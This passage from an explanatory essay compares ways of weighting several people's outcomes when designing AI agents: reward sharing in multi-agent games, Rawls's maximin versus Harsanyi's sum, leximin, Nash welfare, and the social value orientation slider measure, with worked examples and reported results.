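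Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, looked for the largest s that still produces full cooperation. They trained seven agents to be selfish in versions of Cleanup and Harvest, then lowered s in stages, with five runs for each game. In Harvest, the average collective return rose from 295 at s = 0.33 to 540 at s = 0.29, and lower values did not improve it. In Cleanup, the return peaked at about 4,600 at s = 0.25. Agents therefore did as well as they would with a team reward while weighting each of the others only 40% as much as themselves in Harvest, and 50% in Cleanup.

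### The altruism level

In a two-player game, one can calculate the required weight exactly. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (Xu, Braud and colleagues, 2026) gives each player its own payoff plus α times the other's. The required weight, called the altruism level, is the smallest α that makes the best joint outcome an equilibrium.

Take a prisoner's dilemma in which a lone defector gets 4, mutual cooperators get 3 each, mutual defectors get 2 each, and a lone cooperator gets 1. If the other player cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 + 3α and defecting is worth 4 + α. Cooperation is stable when the first is at least as large as the second, which gives

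α = (4 − 3)/(3 − 1) = 0.5.

The numerator is what the defector gains, and the denominator is what the other player loses. (Xu and colleagues' own proposal replaces the payoffs with their logarithms, which changes the threshold.)

A weight α below the altruism level can make one player worse off. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the altruism level is 2/3. If both players have an α of 0.4, each prefers to defect when the other cooperates and to cooperate when the other defects. In each stable outcome, one player gets 5 and the other gets 0.

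Papers define these weights differently, and even use the same letter for different things. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, multiply the agent's own payoff by 1 − α. The threshold in the 4, 3, 2, 1 game then looks like this:

| Objective | Threshold for cooperation | Equal weight on both players |
|---|---|---|
| Own + α × other's (Xu and colleagues) | α = 1/2 | α = 1 |
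| (1 − α) × own + α × other's (Peysakhovich and Lerer) | α = 1/3 | α = 1/2 |
| s × own + (1 − s) × other's (Willis and colleagues) | s = 2/3 | s = 1/2 |

An auditor who reads that an agent has "α = 0.5" needs the formula to tell whether the agent barely cooperates in this game or gives the other player's outcome the same weight as its own.

### Learning to hunt the stag

Agents may not learn to cooperate even when cooperation is stable. In a stag hunt, two players each choose to hunt a stag or forage. A player gets the highest reward when both hunt and the lowest when hunting alone. The game's altruism level is zero because selfish players have no reason to abandon a joint hunt, yet learning agents often end up foraging.

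Peysakhovich and Lerer tested whether caring about the partner would help. In their basic game, hunting together gave each player 2 and foraging always gave 1, while the payoff for hunting alone varied. When that payoff is −2, a selfish player should hunt only if it thinks its partner is at least 75% likely to hunt. For a player that weights both players' payoffs equally, the threshold is 37.5%, partly because it also counts its partner's loss from hunting alone.

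Researchers trained pairs of agents in which neither, one or both players weighted their own and their partner's payoffs equally. These prosocial players made joint hunting more likely, and having one in the pair helped almost as much as having two. Even a self-interested designer who controls only one agent therefore has a reason to make it prosocial, because doing so can raise that agent's own long-run payoff.

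The results were less encouraging in groups of five. A single prosocial agent helped a lot when it was the central agent and the other four played only with it, but it had little influence when everyone played with everyone. In another game, where each agent chose an effort from 0 to 5 and the payoff depended on the lowest effort in the group, even five prosocial agents coordinated poorly.

The difficulty of exploration also affected the results. In a version on a 5 × 5 grid, catching the stag together gave each agent 5 points and a plant gave 1. The stag chased the nearest agent, so agents early in training seldom reached it at the same moment, and making one of them prosocial had little effect. Peysakhovich and Lerer warned that in a social dilemma a partner may exploit a prosocial agent.

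### Rewards for what others did

Agents receive a team reward whatever they do themselves, a problem that doesn't appear in Harsanyi's arguments. If six teammates gather many apples while the seventh spins in circles, the reward reinforces the seventh's spinning. Researchers call this the spurious reward problem, or the lazy agent problem when an agent ends up doing nothing useful. Hughes and colleagues gave it as the reason simply optimizing the group's reward was ineffective.

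Part of the trouble is that the total reward is noisy. If the rewards of seven agents vary independently and by the same amount, the variance of the total is seven times that of one agent's reward, so an agent needs about seven times as many episodes to detect the same effect of its own actions. Once a teammate has become competent, a beginner's clumsy practice can also lower the total, which pushes the beginner towards doing nothing.

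Xu and colleagues trained seven agents in Cleanup on the sum of everyone's rewards. Only two learned to harvest, the rest cleaned or did nothing, and the group ate about 40 apples per episode. Agents trained on the sum of the logarithms of their returns ate about 120. A perfect optimizer of the plain sum would have matched that total, so the result is evidence about how well agents learn from the sum, not about whether the sum is a good goal. Training also lasted only 300,000 steps, whereas Willis and colleagues trained for 18 million steps per stage. Guo, Shi and colleagues got good results in Cleanup with a common reward.

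Keeping some individual reward seems to help. When Willis and colleagues trained new groups of agents that had only played alone, partial sharing gave the best results in both games, ahead of the team reward. They suggest that the stronger individual incentive helps agents learn which of their own actions matter.

### Totals that hide who does the work

In one of Willis and colleagues' Cleanup runs, an agent became a full-time cleaner and harvested no apples. Whether this is unfair depends on whether the agents actually transfer rewards to each other. Suppose the other six agents harvest equal amounts, and each keeps a quarter of its reward (s = 0.25) and splits the rest equally among the other agents. If the transfers actually happen, the cleaner ends up with about 86% of what each harvester gets. If they exist only in the training objective, the cleaner gets nothing, though the collective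 return is the same.

In Harvest, a single agent playing alone collected more apples than seven agents did in total, because the seven coordinated badly. Willis and colleagues point out that under the team reward, everyone would be better off if one agent harvested and the other six stayed in an empty corner. An auditor can't tell from the sum whether an idle agent is lazy or helpfully keeping out of the way. The auditor also needs each agent's reward before sharing and a record of who did the cleaning.

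### When weights should be unequal

The aggregation theorem yields a weighted sum but doesn't determine the weights. Greaves accepts that Harsanyi established at most this weighted form, and *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) notes that the theorem can't guarantee equal weights unless the scale of each person's utility is meaningful. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk get equal weights by adding a principle of impartiality, which is the anonymity condition applied to levels of well-being. Under this principle, an outcome stays equally good if people trade places.

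Some unequal weights are consistent with impartiality because they correct the data. If one person's outcomes are measured in units a tenth the usual size, a weight of 1/10 puts them on the common scale. A delegate who speaks for five people can reasonably count five times. Other weights reflect prior claims, such as the farmers' water rights, and those claims need a separate defence.

Players can also keep more of their own rewards and still have reason to cooperate if they share the rest unequally. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) studies a "cyclical" three-player prisoner's dilemma in which players can keep at most 3/5 of their rewards if they divide the rest equally, but 3/4 if they choose who gets it. The same figures arise in a three-player ring where each player who cooperates loses 1 and gives one neighbour 3. Players in this ring can keep the most when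 each gives the rest to the player who helps it.

Weights can also favour someone without anyone stating it. Doubling a person's weight has the same effect as recording their outcomes in units half the size, so whoever sets the units can set the weights. When a model learns from pooled ratings, a user who rates a thousand answers usually has more influence than one who rates ten. Reward sharing also involves favouritism, since each agent gives its own reward more weight than any other agent's. In Willis and colleagues' games this did not reduce the total, because all seven agents had the same bias. When an agent works for one company and deals with thousands of customers, no matching bias towards the customers offsets its bias towards the company.

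Swapping people's outcomes is one way to detect favouritism. Suppose a designer gives the third person in the example a weight of 2 because they do so badly in A. The weighted sums for A, B and C become 22, 23 and 22, so B wins. Swapping the first and third people's outcomes in A gives 1, 10 and 10. The weighted sum rises from 22 to 31, although one person is still left with 1. The extra weight favours the third person even when somebody else is worst off. To protect whoever is worst off, the weight has to depend on people's outcomes instead of who they are.

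## Protecting the worst-off, and the functions between that and the sum

Maximin puts all the weight on the lowest outcome, whoever has it. Its best-known defender is John Rawls, whose difference principle applies it to the resources that a society's institutions distribute. Harsanyi, who defended the sum, was one of Rawls's sharpest critics. Several functions that researchers use to train agents fall between maximin and the sum.

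### Rawls's case for maximin

Rawls imagined people agreeing on principles for their society from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their own wealth, talents or beliefs. (Researchers have since asked real people to choose principles for AI in this way.) Harsanyi's observer has an equal chance of being anyone and therefore maximizes the average, but Rawls's people have no probabilities to work with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* lists three conditions under which Rawls thought it rational to choose the option with the best worst outcome:

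- There is little or no basis for estimating probabilities.
- The option guarantees something acceptable, so people care relatively little about getting more.
- The alternatives could all leave them with something they couldn't accept.

Rawls later said that his argument depends mostly on the second and third conditions. The choice is final and shapes everything else in a person's life, so someone who gambled on the principle of utility might permanently lose the freedom to practise their religion. Critics often reply that Rawls's people must be unusually afraid of risk. Rawls denied this, and the encyclopedia compares their caution to buying health or home insurance, which makes sense even for people who enjoy gambling.

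This argument supports something weaker than full maximin. Suppose that in the three-person example an outcome of 1 means destitution, while anything above 4 is a decent life. The conditions then count against A, but they give no reason to prefer C to B, because everyone in B also has a decent life. Likewise, according to the encyclopedia, maximin isn't a rational strategy even behind the veil if the alternatives already guarantee basic liberties, equal opportunities and a social minimum. A designer persuaded only by this argument could set a floor of 4, maximize the sum among the situations that respect it, and choose B.

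Rawls had other arguments for going further. One is that people must choose principles they could willingly live by wherever they end up, and few could willingly give up their own prospects so that richer people can have more. *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (Otsuka, 2025) discusses another, which appeals to reciprocity and starts from an equal division of income and wealth. In the example, C is the equal division, with 5.5 for each person. Under B, the first two people have more than 5.5 and the third has less, so the first two gain at the third's expense.

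The appeal to reciprocity doesn't involve gambling. Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, wrote that maximin as a standard of fair distribution and maximin as a rule for choosing under uncertainty are "two very different things". Someone can therefore reject the rule and still accept the standard.

### Harsanyi's reply

In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, Harsanyi (1975) attacked both. His example against the rule for uncertain choices is a person choosing between a dull, badly paid job in New York and an excellent one in Chicago. The Chicago job requires a flight, and the worst possible outcome of a flight is a fatal crash, so under maximin the person should stay in New York, however unlikely a crash is. By the same reasoning, nobody should ever cross a street. Rawls agreed that maximin is usually a poor guide to choices like these. The traveller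 knows that crashes are rare, so the first of the three conditions is not met.

The example against the standard of distribution is harder to answer. A doctor has enough antibiotic to treat only one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy and would recover fully, while the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. Under the difference principle, the drug goes to the cancer patient, who is worse off. Harsanyi thought that, by both utilitarian and common-sense standards, it should go to the otherwise healthy patient.

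Harsanyi was most disturbed that maximin gives the worst-off person absolute priority, so a tiny gain to that person outweighs any loss to anyone else. In the three-person example, maximin prefers an outcome where everyone has 1.1 over situation A, even though the change takes 8.9 from each of the first two people to give the third 0.1. It would make the same choice if a million people stood to lose 8.9 each.

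Rawls answered that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle", meant for a society's basic institutions and not for a doctor's decisions. Harsanyi replied that a country faces the same choice when it decides whether its medical resources go first to the patients who would benefit most or to the most hopelessly ill, a decision that affects hundreds of thousands of people. He also asked at what number of people the principles of morality are supposed to change. That question partly misses Rawls's point, which concerned the kind of institution and not just its size. But a national health system is a large institution that deeply affects people's lives, so Harsanyi's example still counts against Rawls.

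Harsanyi did see a practical use for maximin. It requires fewer detailed comparisons between people than the sum does, so economists can use it as an approximation, for instance when they study income taxes. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that the main dispute comes from the different ideals their set-ups express, reciprocity between free people for Rawls and impersonal concern for Harsanyi, and isn't really about decision theory. If Moehler is right, a designer can't settle it by working out which rule is more rational under uncertainty.

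### From basic institutions to AI systems

Rawls's restriction to basic institutions seems to exclude most AI systems, but Gabriel (2022) argues in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* that some fall within it, because these institutions now consist partly of technology. Courts use risk scores when they decide on bail and parole. Other systems help determine who gets a loan, insurance, public housing or welfare payments.

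Gabriel, a research scientist at DeepMind, takes from Rawls two grounds for applying principles of justice. The first is that many separate transactions can add up to inequalities that threaten people's equal standing, even if each one looks harmless. A credit-scoring system can contribute to this, because labelling someone a risk raises the price of their loan, which makes them more likely to default. The second is that an institution profoundly affects people's life chances, as decisions about parole and housing clearly do.

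Under this standard, an AI system that is part of such an institution should make the worst-off at least as well off as any other possible design would. A system that slightly improves on the status quo could still fail if another design would do more for them. Gabriel also argues that building any system and then compensating the losers through taxes isn't enough, partly because money can't fully make up for lost social standing and self-respect.

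Gabriel calls the argument's extension to a wider set of systems "somewhat inconclusive". Search engines and recommendation systems, for example, also affect people deeply, but it is less clear that they meet the first ground. The standard applies to a system's effect on a whole practice, such as lending, so it doesn't follow that an agent should apply maximin to each loan or patient. Doing so would recreate the problem in Harsanyi's doctor example and, as Franke argued, wouldn't ensure fairness across society.

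### Breaking ties

Maximin has another problem, which is easier to repair. It ranks (10, 10, 1) and (1, 1, 1) as equally good because the lowest outcome is 1 in both. A maximin agent might therefore choose either, even though two people have ten times as much in the first and nobody has less.

Leximin breaks the tie by comparing the second-lowest outcomes when the lowest are equal, then the third-lowest if those are equal too, and so on. Here the second-lowest outcomes are 10 and 1, so it picks (10, 10, 1). Harsanyi noted that Rawls favoured this version when a more specific principle was needed.

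When two options are equally good for the worst-off person, leximin still gives absolute priority to the next worst-off. In an example from Gibson's *Rawlsian Contractualism and Healthcare Allocation*, it ranks (6, 6, 2) above (55, 5, 2). The lowest outcome is 2 in both, so the second-lowest determines the ranking, and a gain of one unit for that person outweighs a loss of 49 for the best-off.

Leximin is also awkward to train on, because no single numerical score can reproduce its order when outcomes can take any value. Designers can approximate it by attaching weights to ranks. *Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zimmer, Glanois and colleagues, 2021) describes a function that sorts the outcomes from lowest to highest and gives the lowest the largest weight. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, A scores 3 × 1 + 2 × 10 + 1 × 10 = 33, B scores 34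 and C scores 33. Equal weights give the utilitarian sum, and weights of 1, 0 and 0 give maximin. If each weight is many times larger than the next, the function approaches leximin. Because the weights are attached to ranks rather than to individuals, the score stays the same when people trade places.

### Rewarding agents for raising the minimum

Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri built maximin into agents called RAWL·E (*Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, 2025). Four agents live on a small grid where berries grow. They lose health at every step, regain some by eating berries, and can throw berries to one another. An agent's well-being is an estimate of how long it could survive, based on its health and the berries it carries.

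After each action, a RAWL·E agent compares the lowest well-being in the group before and after. It adds 0.4 to its own reward if the minimum rose, subtracts 0.4 if it fell, and adds nothing if it stayed the same. The researchers cut these agents' reward for eating a berry from 1.0 to 0.8 so that they wouldn't simply get more reward than the comparison agents. Both kinds of agent earned 0.5 for throwing a berry to another agent, so the comparison agents weren't purely selfish.

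This social preference contains a maximin term. The term has a fixed size, so it doesn't give the worst-off agent absolute priority, and an agent earns as much for raising the minimum slightly as for raising it a lot. The paper's algorithm applies the penalty whenever the minimum falls, but in its description of the rewards, the penalty applies only if the agent could have raised the minimum and did something else. Health declines at every step, so the algorithm can punish an agent for a decline it couldn't prevent.

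In one test, each agent could harvest only its own allotment, and some allotments were more fertile than others. The results are averages over 2,000 episodes of up to 50 steps:

| Measure | Comparison agents | RAWL·E agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest well-being | 7.18 | **10.82** |
| Total well-being | 51.50 | **59.80** |
| Gini coefficient of well-being | 0.20 | **0.10** |
| Fewest berries eaten by any agent | 3.79 | 4.50 |
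| Total berries eaten | 18.94 | 20.60 |

The Gini coefficient measures inequality and is 0 when everyone has the same amount. The three differences in well-being were statistically significant, but the two differences in the number of berries eaten weren't. Well-being includes the berries an agent carries, so throwing one to the worst-off agent raises that agent's well-being immediately. The reward encourages this, and the test then measures it. The evidence that the worst-off agents ate more is much weaker.

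Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri's longer version of the paper (2024) gives full results for a second test, in which only tall agents could reach some berries and only short agents could see others. The lowest well-being rose from 5.81 to 7.69, but the difference in the fewest berries eaten again wasn't significant.

### Why a mixture beat maximin at its own goal

Woodgate and Ajmeri (2025), in *Combining Normative Ethics Principles to Learn Prosocial Behaviour*, compared maximin with other principles in a similar game. Each agent could collect berries of only one colour, and some colours were more plentiful. An agent got a positive or negative sanction depending on whether the group's situation had improved according to the agent's principle. Improvement meant higher total well-being under the utilitarian principle, a higher minimum under maximin, and smaller distances from the average under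 the egalitarian principle. A fourth kind of agent, PriENE, used the mean of the sanctions from these principles, and a fifth pursued only its own reward.

| Agents | Fewest berries | Total berries | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested | 2.06 | 69.12 | 0.43 |
| Utilitarian | 1.96 | 77.14 | 0.48 |
| Maximin | 2.09 | **79.51** | 0.42 |
| Egalitarian | **3.23** | 65.82 | 0.38 |
| PriENE (mixture) | 2.81 | 78.64 | **0.37** |

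Agents trained on maximin collected the most berries as a group, but barely raised the minimum above the self-interested level. Agents trained on the mixture raised the minimum much more, and their total was almost as high. The egalitarian agents had the highest minimum but the lowest total.

Woodgate and Ajmeri don't test why the mixture beat maximin. One plausible reason is that the maximin sanction gives an agent no information unless the lowest outcome changes. Suppose four agents have well-being of 2, 3, 9 and 10, and the richest gives one unit to the second-poorest, which makes the list 2, 4, 9 and 9. The lowest outcome and the total don't change, so the maximin and utilitarian sanctions are both zero. But the sum of the distances from the average falls from 14 to 12, so the egalitarian sanction is positive, and a third of it counts toward the mixture. The agent therefore learns to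 give berries to poor agents, which will help when the recipient is the poorest.

These results are preliminary averages from one game, without any measure of variation between runs, so the difference between 2.06 and 2.09 could easily be noise. Still, they give a designer who cares about the worst-off a reason to train agents on several functions and compare the minimum each produces.

### One parameter between the sum and maximin

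*Rawls versus utilitarianism in the light of political liberalism* finds the argument for maximin unconvincing, but concludes that the debate reveals the sum to be "merely one possible function among many". Economists and computer scientists often use a family of functions with a single parameter g, which sets the aversion to inequality:

W = the sum of u^(1−g)/(1−g) over everyone's outcomes u.

When g = 1, the formula would divide by zero, so the logarithm of u replaces it. At g = 0, the function is the utilitarian sum. As g grows without limit, the function approaches leximin.

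Zimmer and colleagues set three requirements for a fair social welfare function. The score must stay the same when people swap outcomes. It must rise when someone gains and nobody loses. It must also rise when a richer person gives something to a poorer one, as long as the gift is smaller than the gap between them. The utilitarian sum fails the last requirement because a gift leaves the total unchanged. Maximin fails the second, as the tie between (10, 10, 1) and (1, 1, 1) showed. Every function in the family with a finite g above zero meets all three if all outcomes are positive.

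The parameter has a fairly intuitive meaning. A small gain to someone with half as much as another person counts 2^g times as much:

| g | Weight on a gain to someone with half as much | Choice in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | the same | A |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | B, by a hair |
| 1 | 2 times | B |
| 2 | 4 times | B |
| 10 | about 1,000 times | B |
| 11 | about 2,000 times | C |

As g rises, the choice changes from A to B just below 0.5 and from B to C between 10 and 11. People who disagree about whether g should be 1 or 5 would therefore still choose B. C is chosen only when g is very high because moving from B to C takes 2 units in total from the first two people and gives the third only 0.5.

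In training, the parameter sets weights that change as the agents learn. In Zimmer and colleagues' derivation, the update multiplies the learning signal for each person's outcome by u^(−g), where u is that person's current expected return. Someone who falls behind therefore gets more weight and loses it after catching up.

**When a language model should ask a question.** *When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) applies this family of welfare functions to the common problem of vague requests, where a language model can either guess what the user wants or ask. Guessing favours people with common tastes, while asking takes up everyone's time.

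One experiment used data on how 5,000 people ranked ten kinds of sushi. A simulated system had to work out which kinds were among a user's top two. It could ask about any of them and then guess the rest. Each user's score was 10, minus 1 for every wrong guess and 0.3 for every question. The best policy was to ask four questions with g = 0, nine with g = 5, and all ten with g = 10. When the system asks all ten, everyone scores exactly 7, so nobody does badly because of unusual tastes.

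In Park and colleagues' theoretical model, the best number of questions can rise at first as aversion to inequality (g) increases, and then fall back to zero. Each question lowers a user's score by as much as a correct answer raises it, so asking about everything leaves every user with a score of zero. A designer who sets g therefore also has to know how much a question burdens the user.

### Nash welfare and its zero point

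At g = 1, the function adds up the logarithms of everyone's outcomes. This ranks options the same way as multiplying the outcomes, which is Nash welfare. Equal percentage changes count equally, so going from 1 to 2 is worth as much as going from 10 to 20, and doubling one person's outcome exactly offsets halving another's. Each unit counts for more when it goes to a poorer person, but a large enough gain to others can outweigh a poorer person's loss, so Harsanyi's objection to absolute priority doesn't apply.

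It is also the only function in the family whose ranking always stays the same when one person's units change, as in the earlier example with rescaled outcomes.

**Proportional fairness.** Engineers first used the logarithmic form to share capacity in telecommunications networks. As Xu and colleagues formally define it, an option is proportionally fair if the percentage gains and losses from moving to any other option add up to zero or less. Such an option always has the highest product.

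However, the option with the highest product may not be proportionally fair if the designer has only a few separate options. In the three-person example, moving from B to A changes the outcomes by +43%, +67% and −80%. These add up to about +30%, so B isn't proportionally fair, even though it has the highest product. This means a blend of the two would do better. If the three people could spend a fifth of their time in A and the rest in B, their average outcomes would be 7.6, 6.8 and 4.2, with a product of 217 instead of 210. When the designer can blend options freely, as with water or network capacity, the option with the highest product is also the proportionally fair one.

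**Where zero lies.** The main weakness of Nash welfare is that percentages depend on the zero point. Suppose we add 5 to every outcome in the example, perhaps because everyone already had 5 units that the original numbers left out:

| Situation | Original outcomes | Product | With 5 added | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 10, 1 | 100 | 15, 15, 6 | **1,350** |
| B | 7, 6, 5 | **210** | 12, 11, 10 | 1,320 |
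| C | 5.5, 5.5, 5.5 | about 166 | 10.5, 10.5, 10.5 | about 1,158 |

The choice switches from B to A, although the gains and losses between them are the same. Moving from B to A would have lost the third person 80% of their outcome, and now it would lose them only 40%. Such a change doesn't alter the choice under the sum, maximin, or the rank weights of 3, 2 and 1, where every score rises by 30. Every function in the family with a finite g above zero has this problem to some degree.

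This can easily happen with user ratings. Suppose two users rate one policy 5 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 5, and rate another 2 and 2. The products are 5 and 4, so the first policy wins. If the same survey ran from 0 to 4, the ratings would be 4 and 0 for the first policy and 1 and 1 for the second. The products would be 0 and 1, so the second policy would win.

Outcomes at or below zero cause more trouble. A single zero makes the product zero, which was the problem with GTAlign's score. With negative outcomes, the product can rank results absurdly, giving (−2, −3, 4) a score of 24 but (2, 2, 2) only 8. Returns in Cleanup can be negative when agents fine one another, so a designer can't simply multiply them.

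Nash welfare therefore needs a meaningful zero point, such as what each person would have if the system did nothing. Shilov and colleagues had one for their farmers, because a farm without irrigation water got no benefit from the scheme. When people would choose different zero points, choosing one is an ethical decision, because Nash welfare gives very high priority to anyone close to zero.

### Sharing the logarithm of a payoff

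Xu and colleagues used Nash welfare to change agents' objectives. In their two-player version, each player's objective is the logarithm of its own payoff plus α times the logarithm of the other player's. When α = 1, both players maximize Nash welfare.

Their theorem gives the altruism level for this objective, which is the smallest α that keeps mutual cooperation stable. Let R be the payoff for mutual cooperation, T the payoff for defecting alone and S the payoff for cooperating alone. If T is larger than R, the threshold is

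α = (log T − log R)/(log R − log S).

Repeating the earlier calculation with logarithms lowers the threshold in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1 from 0.5 to log(4/3)/log 3, or about 0.26. Cooperation is easier to sustain here because the logarithm gives more weight to the loss of the player who ends up with least.

The threshold again depends on the zero point. Adding 10 to each payoff raises it to log(14/13)/log(13/11), or about 0.44. As the added amount grows, the threshold approaches 0.5, because the logarithm is nearly linear over a small range of large numbers. The paper's formal definition instead subtracts the lowest payoff first, although the analysis that follows doesn't do this. Subtracting 1 would leave the lone cooperator with 0, whose logarithm is minus infinity, so any positive α would be enough.

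An α above 0.26 also doesn't guarantee that players will cooperate. If both defect, each has 2. A player who switches to cooperating drops to 1 while the other rises to 4, which changes the switching player's objective from (1 + α) log 2 to 2α log 2. The objective increases only if α is above 1. For any α between 0.26 and 1, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable, much as in a stag hunt. With ordinary payoffs, mutual defection stops being stable once α exceeds 0.5.

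### Training agents on logarithms

For longer games, Xu and colleagues replace payoffs with expected returns. Each agent maximizes the logarithm of its own expected return plus α times the logarithms of everyone else's. The training update divides the learning signal for each agent's return by that agent's expected return. If one agent expects 20 apples and another expects 5, an extra apple for the second agent counts four times as much.

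Xu and colleagues take the logarithm of an expected return, so luck within an episode can average out. In the earlier choice between a certain 3 units each and a coin flip for 8 or nothing, their objective ranks the coin flip higher because it gives each person 4 on average. Park and colleagues apply their function to what each user actually ends up with, so with g = 1 it would rank the certain 3 each higher. Luck in the starting position does not average out in Xu and colleagues' objective, because they take the logarithm separately for each starting state. An agent that often starts far from the apples gets extra weight in those episodes, even if it does well on average.

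The researchers built two learning algorithms from this idea. Fair MAA2C follows the derivation directly. Fair MAPPO uses the weighted signal in a more stable method, but that method's mathematical guarantee no longer applies. There is no proof that either algorithm settles at an equilibrium.

Xu and colleagues tested both in Cleanup. In the earlier comparison, which used α = 1, agents trained on logarithms ate about three times as many apples as agents trained on the plain sum. They also shared them fairly evenly, while the plain-sum group had a Gini coefficient near 0.8. Xu and colleagues suggest that dividing by expected returns eases the spurious reward problem by reducing the influence of other agents' rewards, and that it encourages agents to explore whenever the group becomes unequal.

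The amount of altruism also mattered. With Fair MAPPO, the group with α = 0.7 ate the most apples. The fully cooperative group, with α = 1, ate the fewest and was the least equal. Agents with α = 0.2 were less willing to coordinate on cleaning the river. The Gini coefficient stayed between about 0.05 and 0.2 in all these groups. Fair MAA2C did best at α = 0.5, but its training was too erratic to support firm conclusions.

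Xu and colleagues point out that apples regrew too quickly for seven agents to exhaust the supply, so the test involved little scarcity. They also tried only one game, with episodes of just 100 steps. The best value of α is therefore unlikely to be the same in other settings, but the general pattern is consistent with Willis and colleagues' finding that partial sharing worked better than a team reward.

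## How people weigh others' outcomes against their own

Several of the agent groups described so far did best when each agent gave the others some weight, but less than it gave itself. Many people seem to make a similar compromise. Psychologists have studied it since the 1960s as social value orientation (SVO), which expresses a person's weight on others as an angle. A designer might hope to use this research to set an agent's weight on others, so it matters what the angle measures.

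### Given and effective payoffs

The idea rests on interdependence theory, which the psychologists Harold Kelley and John Thibaut developed to explain how people behave when their outcomes depend on each other. They distinguished given payoffs, which are what a situation offers, from effective payoffs, which are what the results are worth to people once they take into account everything they care about. The earlier prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 shows the difference:

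| Result for the player | Given payoff | Own + 0.5 × other's | Own + other's | Own − other's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 4.5 | 6 | 0 |
| Player defects alone | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Player cooperates alone | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | −5 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 0 |

A player who gives both payoffs equal weight does better by cooperating whatever the other does, so this player faces no dilemma. A competitive player, who wants to be as far ahead as possible, always does better by defecting. A player who gives the other's payoff a weight of 0.5 does best by choosing the opposite of what the other player chooses, as with the earlier weight of 0.4.

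So researchers can't work out people's weights just by watching them play, because choices also depend on what people expect from each other. Those expectations vary with SVO too, according to a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others) by Pletzer, Balliet and colleagues (2018), *Social Value Orientation, Expectations, and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*. Psychologists avoid the problem with tasks in which one person alone decides what both people get.

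### The slider measure

One of the two most widely used tasks is the slider measure, which Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf (2011) introduced in *Measuring Social Value Orientation*. It has six items. Each is a line of nine possible allocations between the respondent and a stranger, and the respondent picks one. Here is how one respondent might answer:

| Item | One end (self, other) | Other end | Choice |
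|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85, 85 | 85, 15 | 85, 85 |
| 2 | 85, 15 | 100, 50 | 100, 50 |
| 3 | 50, 100 | 85, 85 | 85, 85 |
| 4 | 50, 100 | 85, 15 | 68, 58 |
| 5 | 100, 50 | 50, 100 | 81, 69 |
| 6 | 100, 50 | 85, 85 | 91, 72 |
| **Average** | | | **85, about 70** |

The score is the angle

SVO = arctan((mean to other − 50)/(mean to self − 50)).

The formula subtracts 50 because the items lie around a circle centred on (50, 50). This respondent's score is arctan(20/35), or about 30°.

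Murphy and colleagues prefer to use the angle itself, but they also give cut-offs for four categories. They worked out how a perfectly consistent person of each type would score and put each cut-off halfway between neighbouring types:

| Category | Range | Score of a consistent person |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic: maximizes the other's outcome | above 57.15° | 61.39° |
| Prosocial: maximizes the total, or equality | 22.45° to 57.15° | 37.09° to 52.91° |
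| Individualistic: maximizes own outcome | −12.04° to 22.45° | −7.82° to 7.82° |
| Competitive: maximizes own lead | below −12.04° | −16.26° |

At 30°, the respondent is prosocial.

### Why the angle isn't a weight

The angle in a Slider score can't be converted directly into a weight on the other person's outcome by taking its tangent. That conversion works for an angle on a graph with one's own outcome on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical axis, where 30° corresponds to a weight of tan 30°, or about 0.58.

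Suppose someone maximizes their own outcome plus w times the other person's. On each item, this person goes to one end of the line. Item 6 lets them give up 15 so that the other gains 35, which is worthwhile if w is above 0.43. Item 5 trades one for one, so giving is worthwhile only if w is above 1. Working through all six items gives:

| Weight on the other's outcome (w) | Slider score |
|---|---|
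| between 0 and 0.41 | 7.82° |
| between 0.43 and 1 | 37.09° |
| between 1 and 2.33 | 52.91° |
| above 2.33 | 61.39° |

Someone who values a stranger's dollar at 45 cents therefore gets the same score as someone who values it at 95 cents. The respondent at 30° chose middle points on items 4, 5 and 6, which no single value of w can explain. They may dislike inequality, prefer compromises, or be unsure.

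The angle also hardly separates two motives that would lead to different social welfare functions. A person who always minimizes the gap between the two outcomes scores 37.48°, while one who maximizes the total can score 37.09°. In the three-person example, someone who minimizes gaps would favour C and someone who maximizes the total would favour A.

Murphy and colleagues added nine optional items to distinguish people who care about equality from people who care about the total. One item offers a range of splits, from 100 for the chooser and 50 for the other person to 70 for the chooser and 100 for the other person. A person who cares about equality chooses about 81 each, while a person who cares about the total takes 70 and gives 100. Among 79 people who made consistently prosocial choices, 54% made choices closer to equality and 45% made choices closer to the largest total. The most common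 single pattern, at 29%, was to maximize the total every time.

Careless answers can look prosocial too. A respondent who picks the middle allocation on every item scores about 23°, just above the prosocial cut-off. Bakker and Dijkstra (2021), in *Comparing the Slider Measure of Social Value Orientation with Its Main Alternatives*, found that the measure doesn't spread random answers evenly across the categories. One safeguard is to exclude anyone whose average allocation is less than 35 points from (50, 50). This would exclude the respondent who always picks the middle, whose average is about 33 points away.

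### How people score

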